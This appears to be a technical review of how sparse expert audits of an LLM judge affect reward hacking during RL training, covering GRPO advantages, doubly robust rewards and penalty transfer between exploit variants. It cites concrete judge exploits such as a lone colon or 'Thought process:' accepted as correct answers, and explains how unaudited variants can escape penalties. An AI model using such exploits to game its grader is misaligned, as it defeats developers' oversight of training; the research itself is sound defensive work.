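# How penalties from sparse audits generalize across variants of a judge exploit

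## The judge, the audits and what counts as a variant of an exploit

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a question several times, a grader scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A short program can do the grading when right answers have a fixed form. For other tasks, developers often use a second language model as a judge, which compares each answer with a reference solution and accepts or rejects it. This judge is practical to run on every output, but it makes mistakes, including accepting some outputs that don't do the task. Training then makes those outputs more common, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

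An expert, or a slower and stronger checking program, would catch most of these outputs but costs too much to use on all of them. One compromise is to audit a small share and lower the reward for any output that the judge wrongly accepted. The judge still has its flaw, so unaudited outputs that exploit it still earn full reward. The penalties might nevertheless make those outputs less common, or the model might shift to similar outputs that the judge still overrates. A direct experiment would audit some variants of an exploit, exempt others and track what happened to the exempt ones. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the evidence comes from studies that address the question in different ways. Comparing them requires care about what counts as the same exploit.

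### One training step

The policy is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used a simple training loop. At each step, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 8 answers to each of 32 mathematics problems. A judge model compared every answer with the reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. The policy wrote 76,800 answers over 300 steps, far too many for an expert to read.

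The training method in that study, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each output with the other outputs for the same prompt. For a group of K outputs with rewards r₁ to r_K, the advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ is the group's mean reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update then moves the policy's parameters along the sum of A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x), where π(y_i | x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y_i for prompt x. An output with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. If every output in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

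An audit takes place after the scoring and before the comparison. The expert's verdict changes an output's reward, and the formula uses the new reward. The audit rate can mean the share of all outputs that the expert checks, or the share of outputs accepted by the judge that the expert checks. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to use a limited audit budget, uses the second definition, which makes sense when the aim is to find wrongly accepted outputs. The paper also assumes that the audit is always right, and warns that a strong checker with blind spots would push the policy toward those blind spots.

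### A judge that accepts answers without mathematics

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a judge exploit when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). It was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them. A single punctuation mark also worked. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same judge accepted a lone colon as the right answer 90.8% of the time. This figure is a false-positive rate, meaning how often a judge accepts a given kind of bad output. Lyu and colleagues test 14 families of such outputs, including flat statements that the answer is correct, with no working and no answer.

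In the example, a judge grades mathematics answers, and three kinds of output contain no mathematics: a bare symbol, an opening phrase and a bare claim of correctness. Each is an exploit, meaning that the judge rewards it but an audit would reject it.

In this example, a group of eight answers to a hard problem contains one correct solution, one bare symbol, one opening phrase and five honest attempts with wrong results. The judge gives the wrong attempts 0 and everything else 1. The expert audits only the symbol. The table shows the advantages without that audit, with the audit when the caught symbol gets 0, and with the audit when it gets −1. Here σ is the sample standard deviation, which divides by K − 1.

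| Output | No audit | Caught symbol gets 0 | Caught symbol gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +1.21 | +1.62 | +1.37 |
| Opening phrase, unaudited | +1.21 | +1.62 | +1.37 |
| Bare symbol, audited | +1.21 | −0.54 | −1.76 |
| Each of five wrong attempts | −0.72 | −0.54 | −0.20 |

Without an audit, both exploits get the same advantage as the correct solution. If an audit catches the symbol and it is scored as an ordinary failure, its advantage becomes negative. The opening phrase's advantage rises, because the phrase keeps its full reward while the group's mean reward falls. Scoring the symbol at −1 instead makes its advantage more negative, and the phrase's advantage is still higher than it was without the audit.

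An exploit's advantage also depends on how many other outputs in its group the judge accepts. By the same formula, in a group of eight, the exploit's advantage is 2.47 if it is the only output accepted and 0.54 if it is one of six accepted.

Li and colleagues work out the general effects of different penalties. Suppose that every accepted output in a group is an exploit and that the audits catch them all. Giving them the reward of an ordinary failure makes all the rewards equal, so the push toward the exploits disappears, but nothing pushes against them. A reward as far below failure as acceptance is above it (−1 in the example) exactly reverses every advantage. If the penalty on one caught output grows without bound, its advantage in a group of eight levels off at −2.47, and the advantage of every other output approaches +0.35, including any exploit that the audit missed. With rewards of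 0 and 1, the comparison within a group never gives an uncaught exploit a negative advantage. If penalties on symbols make opening phrases rarer, something other than this comparison must be the cause.

### A repair test for variants

Two outputs are variants of the same exploit if one repair of the judge would remove the reward for both. A bare symbol and an opening phrase look nothing alike, but the judge may accept them for the same reason. In the example, a developer could have the judge confirm that an output contains some mathematics before comparing it with the reference. Symbols, opening phrases and bare claims would all fail this check, so the three are variants, and the flaw they exploit is the lack of such a check.

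A repair must change what the judge checks, rather than list outputs to refuse, and two checks that a developer could install separately count as two repairs. These limits rule out replacing the judge with an expert, which would make any two exploits variants because it would end the reward for all of them. They also rule out refusing one exact string, since that would end the reward for that string only and no two exploits would be variants. A repair must also leave correct answers accepted, which is harder than it sounds. Lyu and colleagues use a separate rule-based checker for measurement, which reads only a final answer inside a box. It disagreed with a hand audit on 5 of 200 answers, all of them correct answers without a box. A judge that required a box would stop rewarding all three exploits but would also reject some correct answers.

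Similar wording is a poor substitute for this test. Within one family of content-free answers, Lyu and colleagues found strings whose false-positive rates differed from the family's average by as much as 67 percentage points. Similar wording does help in finding candidates. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases close to "Thought process:" and found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" on 16.1% of GSM8K problems. But a search that starts from a phrase and looks for similar ones would not find a colon on its own.

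Two exploits can belong to the same error category without being variants of each other. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), sorts exploits into four classes by what the model takes advantage of: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator itself, or the surrounding software. Padding an answer and flattering the user both fall under surface features, but a judge that learned to ignore length would stop rewarding padding and could still reward flattery. Equal scores don't show that two exploits are variants either. Wang and colleagues explain that a judge reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.

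Zhao and colleagues in effect ran a repair test, though for a different purpose. They removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on GSM8K, the false-positive rate had averaged 87.6% over ten strings, a mix of symbols and opening phrases, and it fell to zero for every one of them. By this test, symbols and opening phrases are variants of the same exploit for that judge on those problems. None of the strings was a bare claim of correctness, so only the thought experiment supports including that third kind in the example.

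The result does not hold in every setting. On a set of general reasoning questions, the same change to the prompt lowered the average only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Lyu and colleagues used a smaller judge from the same model family, with a differently worded prompt that omits the question, and it accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of their problems. Whether two outputs are variants thus depends on the judge, its prompt and the questions, so findings from one judge don't establish it for another.

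Under this definition, two outputs can begin with the same words and still not be variants of the same exploit. Suppose one output is only the words "Thought process:" and another follows those words with a page of confident algebra that reaches a wrong result. If the judge checked for mathematical content, it would stop rewarding the bare phrase. It would still reward the algebra, because it accepts that output for another reason, perhaps a careless comparison of the final numbers.

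Outputs that exploit two flaws are harder to classify. Suppose a judge more readily accepts solutions that are long or that declare themselves correct, and it is given a wrong solution that is very long and ends with such a declaration. If either feature alone would earn the reward, repairing only one flaw doesn't remove it, so the output is a variant of neither the padded answers nor the bare declarations. If the judge accepts the solution only because both features are present, repairing either flaw removes the reward, so the output is a variant of both groups, even though the groups are not variants of each other. An experiment would do best to count these mixed outputs separately.

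The closest published use of the idea involves simulated regulations rather than judges of answers. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models to score well under the rules of 72 simulated institutions, many of them based on real rules that lawmakers or companies later amended. They used a language model to check whether each of the trained models' strategies exploited the weakness that a given amendment closes. They also counted how many independent patches it takes to close a loophole. Many strategies were mixed cases, including a plan for buying cheap airline tickets that matched nine of the ten amendments to the airline's rules.

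Two human annotators labelled 100 pairs of strategy and amendment and agreed on 83 of them. That agreement is decent for a legal judgement but poor for detecting a small effect, because labelling disagreements could hide a change of a few percentage points in the rate of "the same exploit". Simple kinds of output are far easier to label. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, two annotators agreed on the family of all 30 answers that both had labelled. But a family describes only what an answer looks like, and learning whether two families share a flaw requires a trial repair.

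### Two routes from a penalty to an unaudited variant

Repairing the judge changes its verdict on every output that uses the flaw, while an audit penalty changes the reward of only one output and can affect others only through generalization.

One way runs through the policy's shared parameters. The same parameters set the probabilities of all outputs, and an update that makes bare symbols less likely will usually move the probability of opening phrases as well. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the mathematics for an idealized training process with infinitely small steps. Write p_A for the total probability of the audited exploits, g for the direction in which the judge's reward pushes the parameters, and λ for the strength of the penalty. Training then follows g − λ∇p_A. By the chain rule, the probability p_U of the unaudited variants changes at the rate

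∇p_U · g − λ ∇p_U · ∇p_A

The left-hand term is the effect of the judge's reward, which favours opening phrases as long as the judge accepts them more often than the policy's other outputs. The right-hand term is the effect of the penalty. It pushes p_U down if the parameter changes that make symbols more likely also make opening phrases more likely, and up if those changes make opening phrases less likely. Moya and colleagues point out that such products have no fixed sign and that a penalty aimed at the audited exploits may not reduce exploits overall. Even when the sign is favourable, p_U falls only if the effect of the penalty outweighs that of the judge's reward.

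The other way is a learned correction. A developer trains a model on the audit results to predict the judge's errors, then uses its predictions to adjust the reward of every output, audited or not. If the model has learned from audited symbols that the judge over-scores answers without mathematics, the correction also cuts the reward of an opening phrase that no expert has seen. In the group of eight, the phrase's advantage would then turn negative. One design, the doubly robust reward, adds random audits that cancel the correction's own errors on average.

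Here only the model of the judge's errors has to generalize, not the policy. There is some sign that such models can. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 rejected opening sentences to a judge's training data. On general reasoning questions, that judge's false-positive rate for a lone colon was 2.9%, compared with 11.0% for a judge with the same base model but without the extra data. They tested it on fixed strings, with no policy searching for new ones.

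We therefore learn little about one route from evidence about the other. If penalties spread only through shared parameters, the opening phrase keeps its full reward, and training can reinforce it again whenever the policy happens to write it. A learned correction removes that reward but can have flaws that the policy may then exploit. When a run combines a learned correction with ordinary penalties and an unaudited variant becomes rarer, we cannot tell which of them caused the drop without a comparison run that has the correction switched off.

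### Transfer, no effect, drift and over-spreading

Suppose the expert audits only bare symbols, and the symbols become rare. Measuring the effect on opening phrases requires a twin run with the same starting policy, judge and prompts but no penalties. If opening phrases end up rarer than in the twin run, the penalties have transferred. If they are equally common in both runs, the penalties had no effect on them. Drift means that opening phrases, or some other exploit, become more common as the symbols become rarer. Over-spreading means that correct answers become rarer too.

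A rise in an exploit is easy to misread without the twin run, because exploits replace one another even when nobody interferes. In four runs without audits or penalties, Lyu and colleagues first taught the policy two exploits, chosen so that the judge accepted the more frequent one less often. In three of these runs, the more frequent exploit took hold first, but the other had displaced it by the end of training. They also repeated two earlier runs with a fixed rule that rejected the exploit that had originally taken over. A different exploit took over each time, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 in the other. Comparison with the original runs shows that the rule changed which exploit took over. However, a rule that rejects every instance is harsher than sparse audits, and this one left the rewards of all other exploits unchanged, so these runs provide no evidence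 about learned corrections.

Over-spreading can accompany transfer and make the result look better than it is. A policy that stops giving short answers will write no symbols, opening phrases or bare claims, but it will also stop giving correct answers that consist of a single number. A fall in the exploit rate is therefore an improvement only if the rate of correct answers does not fall too. In the analysis of Moya and colleagues, over-spreading happens when correct answers and audited exploits depend on the parameters in similar ways. They saw it in a small artificial decision problem with a neural network as the policy, where a plain penalty on audited exploits at first lowered the probability of both exploits and correct responses.

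Developers speak of whack-a-mole when they close one exploit and meet the next, which is a repeated form of drift. Liu and colleagues simulated this cycle by turning every successful loophole into a written patch after each round of training, so that any later strategy that violated a patch earned nothing. They ran five of the simulated institutions for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. The design may partly explain this, since a strategy earned extra reward for beating the best score so far. The content of the later strategies is better evidence of drift, because in the simulations of drug patents and credit cards the models kept the mechanism of the old exploit and adapted it to the wording of the patches. Those patches don't count as repairs under the repair test, because each removed the reward for one variant and left the flaw in place. One well-aimed repair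 can end a sequence of such variants, whereas unrelated flaws each need their own. A count of exploits over time looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a trial repair of the judge.

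## Statistical theory: what random audits guarantee

Audits cost money, but Moya and colleagues proved that a training run's own records are not enough to find exploits, however long the records grow, even if they include every prompt, output and verdict, along with the policy's parameters and gradients. Small random audits can give every output the right reward on average, including outputs that no expert has read. But sparse audits make the rewards very noisy, which is why transfer between variants still matters.

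### Why the judge's record is not enough

Moya and colleagues compare two possible worlds with the same judge, prompts and starting policy. Every output that the judge accepts is correct in one world, but some accepted outputs are exploits in the other. If the training runs also use the same random numbers, they sample the same outputs, receive the same verdicts and make the same updates at every step. A monitoring program that reads only these identical records will raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its chance of detecting exploits equals its chance of a false alarm.

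Knowing that exploits exist doesn't help to identify them from the judge's verdicts alone. In the running example, the judge accepts both correct solutions and bare symbols. If we swapped the labels, so that symbols counted as correct and solutions as exploits, the record would stay the same, because the judge's verdicts don't depend on the labels. Any guess about an accepted output is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so any method of guessing has an error rate of at least 50% under one of them.

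The swap also shows that no method of using the record to adjust updates is guaranteed to make exploits rarer without making correct outputs rarer. Under the true labels, an update must make symbols rarer and leave solutions at least as common as before. Under the swapped labels, it must make solutions rarer and leave symbols at least as common as before. The update is the same in both cases, so it cannot succeed in both.

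Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a small artificial problem with two equally common groups of accepted outputs, G and H. They trained with a penalty on the gradient of the judge's reward, which other researchers have proposed as a method against reward hacking. Without the penalty, training made H more common and G rarer throughout, which is ideal if H contains the correct answers and harmful if G does. With the strongest penalty, H fell without a fall in G at fewer than a quarter of the recorded times, and G never fell without a fall in H. A developer could not tell from the record which of these results to prefer.

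Keeping the policy close to its starting point has the same limitation. Developers often do this with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the divergence from the starting policy is K, the total probability of exploits can differ from its starting value by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, it can rise or fall by up to 10 percentage points.

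These proofs concern guarantees that hold under every labelling consistent with the judge's verdicts, so a monitor may still work well on a particular task. A developer who knows that a colon does not solve an arithmetic problem can exclude the swapped labelling, but that knowledge comes from understanding the task and isn't in the judge's record. Common sense is less useful against a page of confidently written algebra with a wrong result, because somebody has to check the work.

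Knowing how often the judge makes mistakes is not enough either. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, suppose that a judge accepts wrong outputs at a rate ρ₀ and rejects correct ones at a rate ρ₁. If J is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

(J − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

This equals the true reward on average if the error rates don't depend on what the output contains. With ρ₀ = 0.3 and ρ₁ = 0.1, every accepted output gets 1.17 and every rejected output gets −0.5. A wrong answer that the judge accepts 30% of the time then averages 0, which is its true reward. But a lone colon, with the 90.8% false-positive rate that Zhao and colleagues measured, averages 1.01, about as much as a correct solution. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, and their corrections still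 improved mathematical performance under noise that broke the assumption. But the formula gives all accepted outputs the same reward, so it cannot separate an exploit from a correct answer.

### A reward that is correct on average

To estimate ρ₁ during training, Cai and colleagues send a small random share of the rejected outputs to another language model and divide the number of overturned verdicts by that share. If the share is 5% and the model overturns 3 verdicts, they estimate that the judge wrongly rejected 60 outputs. These appeals find no exploits, because they cover only rejected outputs. But dividing by the sampling rate, known as inverse-propensity weighting, also works for accepted outputs and for rewards. Horvitz and Thompson described the method for surveys in 1952.

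For one output, let J be the judge's score and E the score that the expert would give. Let π be the probability that the expert audits this output (in this section, π always has this meaning and never refers to the policy). A is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if it does not. Finally, m is a prediction of the judge's error, E − J, from a learned correction. A developer without a learned correction can set m to 0. The doubly robust reward is

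J + m + (A/π)(E − J − m)

An output that isn't audited gets J + m, the judge's score plus the predicted error. If the output is audited, the audit shows how much of the error the prediction missed, and the formula adds that remainder multiplied by 1/π to make up for the times the output would not have been audited.

Since A is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, the average of A/π is 1. The average reward is therefore J + m + (E − J − m) = E. The prediction m cancels, so the average is right even when m is wrong. The calculation applies to each output separately, so it holds for every variant of an exploit, including variants nobody has thought of.

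The developer must set m before deciding which outputs to audit. If the correction instead learned from the current audits by memorizing them, it would predict an error of −1 for each symbol the expert had just rejected and 0 for every other symbol. Audited symbols would then get 0 and unaudited ones 1, so at an audit rate of 2%, symbols would average 0.98 instead of 0. Fitting m only to audits from earlier steps avoids this problem.

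The term "doubly robust" comes from statistics, and *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to research on missing data and treatment effects. A medical researcher might model both how patients come to receive a treatment and what outcome to expect for each patient. An estimate that combines the two models approaches the true effect as the data grow if either model is right. In auditing, the audit corresponds to the treatment and the expert's score to the outcome. Unlike most medical researchers, the developer chooses the audit probabilities and so can know them exactly.

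Xu and colleagues train on human choices between pairs of outputs. Their method uses one model of human preferences and another of the policy that wrote the pairs, and its guarantee holds if either model is right. The method involves no cheap judge whose errors an expert samples, so despite the paper's title, it provides no evidence about audits.

If a reward has the right average, a simple policy-gradient update does too, because the update is a weighted sum of the rewards. Li and colleagues prove this for a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. With m = 0, the average update equals the update from auditing every output that the judge accepted. The average is the same whether the expert audits single outputs or whole groups, as long as each output has the same chance of an audit. The equality fails if training divides by the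 standard deviation, clips gradients, or uses an optimizer that rescales each step.

On average, then, random audits don't depend on penalties transferring from one variant to another. Opening phrases lose their reward because they are as likely to be audited as symbols, whatever the policy has learned from penalties on symbols. This holds only if the expert's judgments are correct.

Matching the expert's score doesn't guarantee that exploits will disappear, because scoring them as ordinary failures doesn't discourage them in groups without a correct answer. Li and colleagues therefore sometimes aim for a lower reward. In their arithmetic task, an accepted output gets 1.2, a well-formed failure gets 0.2 and an exploit should average −0.8. When they audit 28% of accepted outputs, a caught exploit must get 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −5.94.

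### Outputs that have no chance of an audit

The guarantee requires every output to have a positive probability of being audited, which statisticians call the positivity condition. If an output's audit probability π is 0, it is never audited and its reward is always J + m. The expert's score then has no effect on the reward, which is correct only if the prediction is correct.

A developer can break this condition without noticing. Suppose experts check 5,000 outputs before training and the developer uses those verdicts throughout. As the policy changes, it writes outputs that were not in the set, and these have no chance of being audited. One theorem by Moya and colleagues uses a fixed audited set, but it assumes that the set contains every exploit the policy could produce during the period studied. That is feasible in an artificial problem with a few hundred possible outputs, but not for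 free text. Their analysis also allows for partial coverage if penalties on the audited exploits reduce the other exploits too, which is a form of transfer.

Auditing only suspicious outputs has the same effect. If a detector selects outputs that contain no letters, experts will see symbols but never an opening phrase. Giving every other output a small chance of an audit restores the guarantee, although those audits then carry very large weights. A developer can safely leave out outputs that the judge rejects if the judge never rejects a correct answer, because J and E are then both 0 for those outputs.

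The direct experiment on transfer would break the condition on purpose, so the statistical guarantee would not apply to the exempt variants.

An incorrect value of π causes a smaller error. Suppose the developer's formula uses π, but the true audit probability is π′. The average reward is then

E + (1 − π′/π)(J + m − E)

The extra term vanishes if either the audit probability or the prediction is right, a property called double robustness. Suppose tired experts skip half of the long outputs assigned to them, so the audit rate for those outputs is 1% instead of the planned 2%. With m = 0, a long exploit now earns 0.5 on average, halfway between a failure and a correct answer.

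### A rare variant and a 2% audit rate

Suppose a policy writes 256 outputs per step, as in Lyu and colleagues' training loop, and an expert audits a random 2% of all outputs, or about 5 per step. Suppose also that opening phrases make up 0.5% of the outputs and that the judge accepts all of them.

The policy writes about 1.28 opening phrases per step, and the expert audits one every 39 steps on average. If their share of outputs stays the same, there is about an 8% chance that none is audited for 100 steps. With ten variants, each as common as opening phrases, the chance that at least one goes unaudited for 100 steps is about 55%. A variant that makes up only 0.05% of outputs has a 46% chance of going unaudited for a whole run of 300 steps.

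With J = 1, E = 0 and m = 0, each opening phrase that escapes audit gets a reward of 1, and each one caught gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.02 = −49. The average reward is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−49) = 0. On average, 49 copies escape before the expert catches one, so the penalty of 49 cancels their undeserved rewards.

The same number follows from a simple deterrence argument. Suppose an exploit earns 1 if it escapes and −F if an expert catches it, while an honest failure earns 0. At an audit rate of π, the exploit's average reward is (1 − π) − πF. This is no higher than the reward for failing when F is at least (1 − π)/π, which is 49 at an audit rate of 2%, 9 at 10% and 1 at 50%. A penalty of −1, like the one in the group of eight earlier, would hardly matter at a random audit rate of 2%, because the exploit would still earn 0.96 on average.

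The threshold is lower if the policy can sometimes succeed honestly. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, exploiting has a lower expected reward than trying honestly when F exceeds (1 − π − s)/π. With s = 0.2 and an audit rate of 2%, the threshold is 39. The policy doesn't calculate this threshold, but it matters because outputs with below-average rewards tend to become rarer during training.

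The developer can also lower the threshold without adding audits. If the judge accepts 40% of the outputs, using the same 5 audits per step only on accepted outputs raises their audit rate from 2% to 5%. The expert then catches an opening phrase about every 16 steps, and the threshold falls from 49 to 19.

The wait for the first audit matters because training continues in the meantime. Every opening phrase that escapes gets full reward, so such phrases can become a larger share of outputs. If they do, the first audit of one comes after fewer training steps, but an average of 49 copies still escape before it. Transfer could reduce the harm done before the expert sees an opening phrase, if earlier penalties on symbols have already made these phrases rarer or a learned correction has already cut their reward.

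### How noisy the corrected reward is

For a single output, the variance of the doubly robust reward is

((1 − π)/π)(E − J − m)²

With a 2% audit rate and no prediction, the variance for an opening phrase is 49 and the standard deviation is 7, although the rewards the formula estimates are only 0 or 1.

The noise spreads to other outputs in the same group. Suppose that in the earlier group of eight the expert catches only the symbol, which gets −49, and training subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The mean is −5.875, so the opening phrase has an advantage of 6.875, compared with 0.625 without an audit, and the wrong attempts have an advantage of 5.875. Training makes all these outputs more likely, including the exploit that the expert missed. The expert catches the opening phrase much less often. On average, the penalties from those catches outweigh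 these increases, but a single run may have few of them.

Capping the penalty would reduce the noise but bring back the error. If the developer never gives a reward below −10, an opening phrase gets an average reward of 0.78, and exploiting is worthwhile again. Xu and colleagues limit the weights in their method to avoid extreme values, and any such limit involves a tradeoff between noise and bias.

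Moya and colleagues describe the same correction applied to gradients instead of rewards. The method weights each audited exploit by one over its audit probability to estimate the parameter change that would make all exploits rarer. The estimate is right on average, but following the estimate from a single batch can make exploits more common.

Another version corrects the advantages directly, after the group comparison. Li and colleagues attribute it to a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), *Audit the group, not the patch*. The expert checks every accepted output in a randomly chosen group, which shows what all the advantages in that group should have been. Let q be the probability of auditing the group. Each advantage in an audited group then becomes

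old advantage + (1/q)(true advantage − old advantage)

Unaudited groups keep their old advantages. The average advantage still matches what a full audit would give, even when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the correction comes after the division. In the group of eight, the opening phrase starts with an advantage of 1.21, and a full audit would change it to −0.35. If the developer audits 2% of groups, the phrase gets about −77 in an audited group and 1.21 in all others.

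According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues measured the variance of several audit schemes on existing attempts by coding agents, and favoured groups with many accepted outputs because this lowers the variance. Sakib and colleagues did not train a policy, so their results concern how well audits estimate an update and do not show what happens to exploits over many updates.

### Predicting the judge's errors

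A good prediction m reduces the noise because the large weight then applies only to the part of the error that m missed. The table shows the rewards for an accepted exploit and an accepted correct solution at a random audit rate of 2%.

| Output | Predicted error m | Reward if not audited | Reward if audited | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0 | 1 | −49 | 7 |
| Exploit | −0.5 | 0.5 | −24.5 | 3.5 |
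| Exploit | −0.9 | 0.1 | −4.9 | 0.7 |
| Correct solution | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct solution | −0.5 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct solution | −0.9 | 0.1 | 45.1 | 6.3 |

A prediction of −0.9 for exploits and 0 for correct solutions removes 99% of the variance. But if the prediction is also −0.9 for correct solutions, they usually get a reward of 0.1, and get 45.1 in the rare cases when they are audited. The average is still 1, but a rare kind of correct answer might go unaudited for a long time, and training would treat it almost as a failure until an audit.

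Even a crude prediction can reduce variance. Suppose half of the accepted outputs are exploits, and the correction does not distinguish them from correct solutions, so it predicts −0.5 for all of them. The average variance over accepted outputs falls by half, from 24.5 to 12.25, but unaudited exploits get the same reward as unaudited correct solutions.

Before the first audit of a new variant, its reward depends on how the correction generalizes from other variants. If the correction has learned from punctuation marks to lower the scores of all answers without mathematics, it might predict −0.9 for an opening phrase, whose reward would then be 0.1 from the start. If it has learned only that the judge over-scores punctuation marks, it will predict 0, and opening phrases will keep their full reward until one is audited. It could also learn that the judge over-scores short answers and reduce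 the rewards of correct one-number answers. All three corrections give the right rewards on average, but they could lead to very different training runs.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses predictions similarly, but to compare language models rather than train them. Its estimator learns from human preferences and takes a judge's prediction as an input. A good prediction reduces the error from having few labels. The estimator should learn to ignore a bad one, and its confidence intervals remain valid. The method can also choose which comparisons humans should label to reduce the variance. These properties are useful for measuring a fixed set of models, but a policy in training can move toward outputs on which the prediction is poor.

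Training on predictions without the audit term removes both the noise and the guarantee. *MemReward* (2026) trains policies with GRPO using true rewards for 20% of the data and predicted rewards for the rest. A graph neural network predicts rewards from links to labelled examples and stays fixed after a warm-up period. Suppose a random 20% of outputs get their true reward and the others get the prediction, with no extra weight on the true rewards. An exploit with a true reward of 0 and a predicted reward of 1 would then earn 0.8 on average, whereas the doubly robust reward would average 0.

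In *MemReward*, the predictor's accuracy stayed stable over 410 training steps, and training still worked when the researchers randomly flipped up to half of the predicted rewards. Random flips affect good and bad outputs alike, so they weaken the training signal without favouring any kind of output. An exploit of the predictor would instead cause training to reward the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The paper leaves both systematic errors and exploitation by the policy to future work.

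## Learning theory: how penalizing one exploit changes the probability of another

Without a learned correction, penalties on bare symbols can affect unaudited opening phrases only through the policy's shared parameters. In small models we can calculate whether the phrases will become rarer or more common. This depends on how much the two exploits have in common, how likely each already is, and the judge's reward, which continues to work against the penalties.

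### Fewer exploits overall, with or without transfer

In the training rule of Moya and colleagues, g − λ∇p_A, the first term is the push from the judge's reward and the second is the penalty on audited exploits. The penalty changes the total probability of all exploits, p_H = p_A + p_U, at the rate

−λ ∇p_H · ∇p_A = −λ ‖∇p_A‖² − λ ∇p_U · ∇p_A

The penalty therefore reduces exploits overall only if ∇p_H · ∇p_A is positive. Under this alignment condition, parameter changes that make the audited exploits more likely also make exploits as a whole more likely.

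Alignment is easier to achieve than transfer, because ‖∇p_A‖² is never negative. If the audited exploits are common, their own decline can satisfy the alignment condition while the unaudited ones become more common. When the condition holds, a developer who tracks only the total exploit rate would see it fall whether the unaudited exploits became rarer or more common.

### Two exploits that share a feature

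Suppose that for one prompt the policy writes a bare symbol with probability p₁ = 0.30, an opening phrase with probability p₂ = 0.05, a correct solution with probability 0.35 and an honest failure with probability 0.30. The policy computes a score z_k, called a logit, for each output and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). Each logit has its own parameter. The two exploits also share a parameter w, which might represent a tendency to answer without mathematics. It adds s·w to both their logits, where s is the strength of this shared feature.

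An expert catches a symbol, and training takes a small step of size η that lowers log p₁. To first order, log p₂ changes by −η ∇log p₁ · ∇log p₂. The four separate parameters contribute −p₁ − p₂ + Σp_k² = −0.35 + 0.305 = −0.045 to the dot product. The derivative of log p₁ with respect to w is s(1 − p₁ − p₂) = 0.65s, and log p₂ has the same derivative, so the shared parameter contributes s²(0.65)². The change is therefore

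Δ log p₂ ≈ −η (0.4225 s² − 0.045)

If s is 0, the opening phrase becomes more likely because it gains some of the probability the symbol loses. A stronger shared feature lowers the phrase's probability along with the symbol's. The two effects balance at s = √(0.045/0.4225), or about 0.33, so the penalty causes drift below that value and transfers above it.

An exact calculation with η = 0.1 agrees. With s = 0, the probability of the symbol falls from 30% to 27.9% and that of the phrase rises from 5.00% to 5.02%, so exploits become rarer overall without any transfer. With s = 0.5, the probabilities fall to 27.6% and 4.96%.

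This calculation leaves out the judge, which still gives the opening phrase full reward. Suppose that accepted outputs earn 1, failures earn 0 and every symbol earns 1 − λ, so that λ = 1 treats symbols as failures and λ = 2 gives them −1. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, log p₂ changes at the rate

0.0135 + 0.06825 s² − λ (0.12675 s² − 0.0135)

The terms without λ come from the judge's reward. They grow with s because the judge's reward for symbols also raises w, which makes opening phrases more likely. The bracket is the earlier dot product multiplied by 0.30, the probability of writing a symbol. The table shows how strong the shared feature must be before opening phrases become rarer.

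| Reward for every symbol | λ | Opening phrases fall if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no value is enough |
| 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.47 |
| −4 | 5 | 0.38 |
| limit of an unlimited penalty | ∞ | 0.33 |

The table assumes that the expert catches every symbol. With random audits of 2% of outputs, a symbol's average reward stays close to 1 unless the penalty is very large, so modest penalties transfer poorly even between closely related exploits. In this example, a caught symbol would need a reward of about −26 before the probability of opening phrases could fall at all, however much the two exploits had in common. The inverse-propensity weight from the previous section, which gives a caught exploit a reward of −49, has the same average effect as λ = 1.

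### A correction that leaves the judge's acceptance rate alone

Exploits are accepted outputs, so a penalty on them can slow the growth of acceptance and take correct outputs down too. Moya and colleagues avoid the first effect by removing the part of the penalty that works against the judge's reward. Their projected audit correction is

−λ [∇p_A − (g · ∇p_A / ‖g‖²) g]

The vector in brackets is perpendicular to g, so at that moment the judge's acceptance probability p grows at the same rate as it would without the correction. If the judge also accepts every correct output, p is the sum of p_H and the probability of correct outputs, p_G, so any probability the correction takes from exploits goes to correct outputs.

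Write v_A and v_H for what remains of ∇p_A and ∇p_H after this projection. The main theorem's assumption of full audit coverage makes v_A and v_H identical. Exploits then become rarer and correct outputs more common whenever

λ ‖v_H‖² > g · ∇p_H

The right-hand side is the speed at which the judge's reward alone would make exploits more common. The theorem also limits q, the share of accepted outputs that are exploits:

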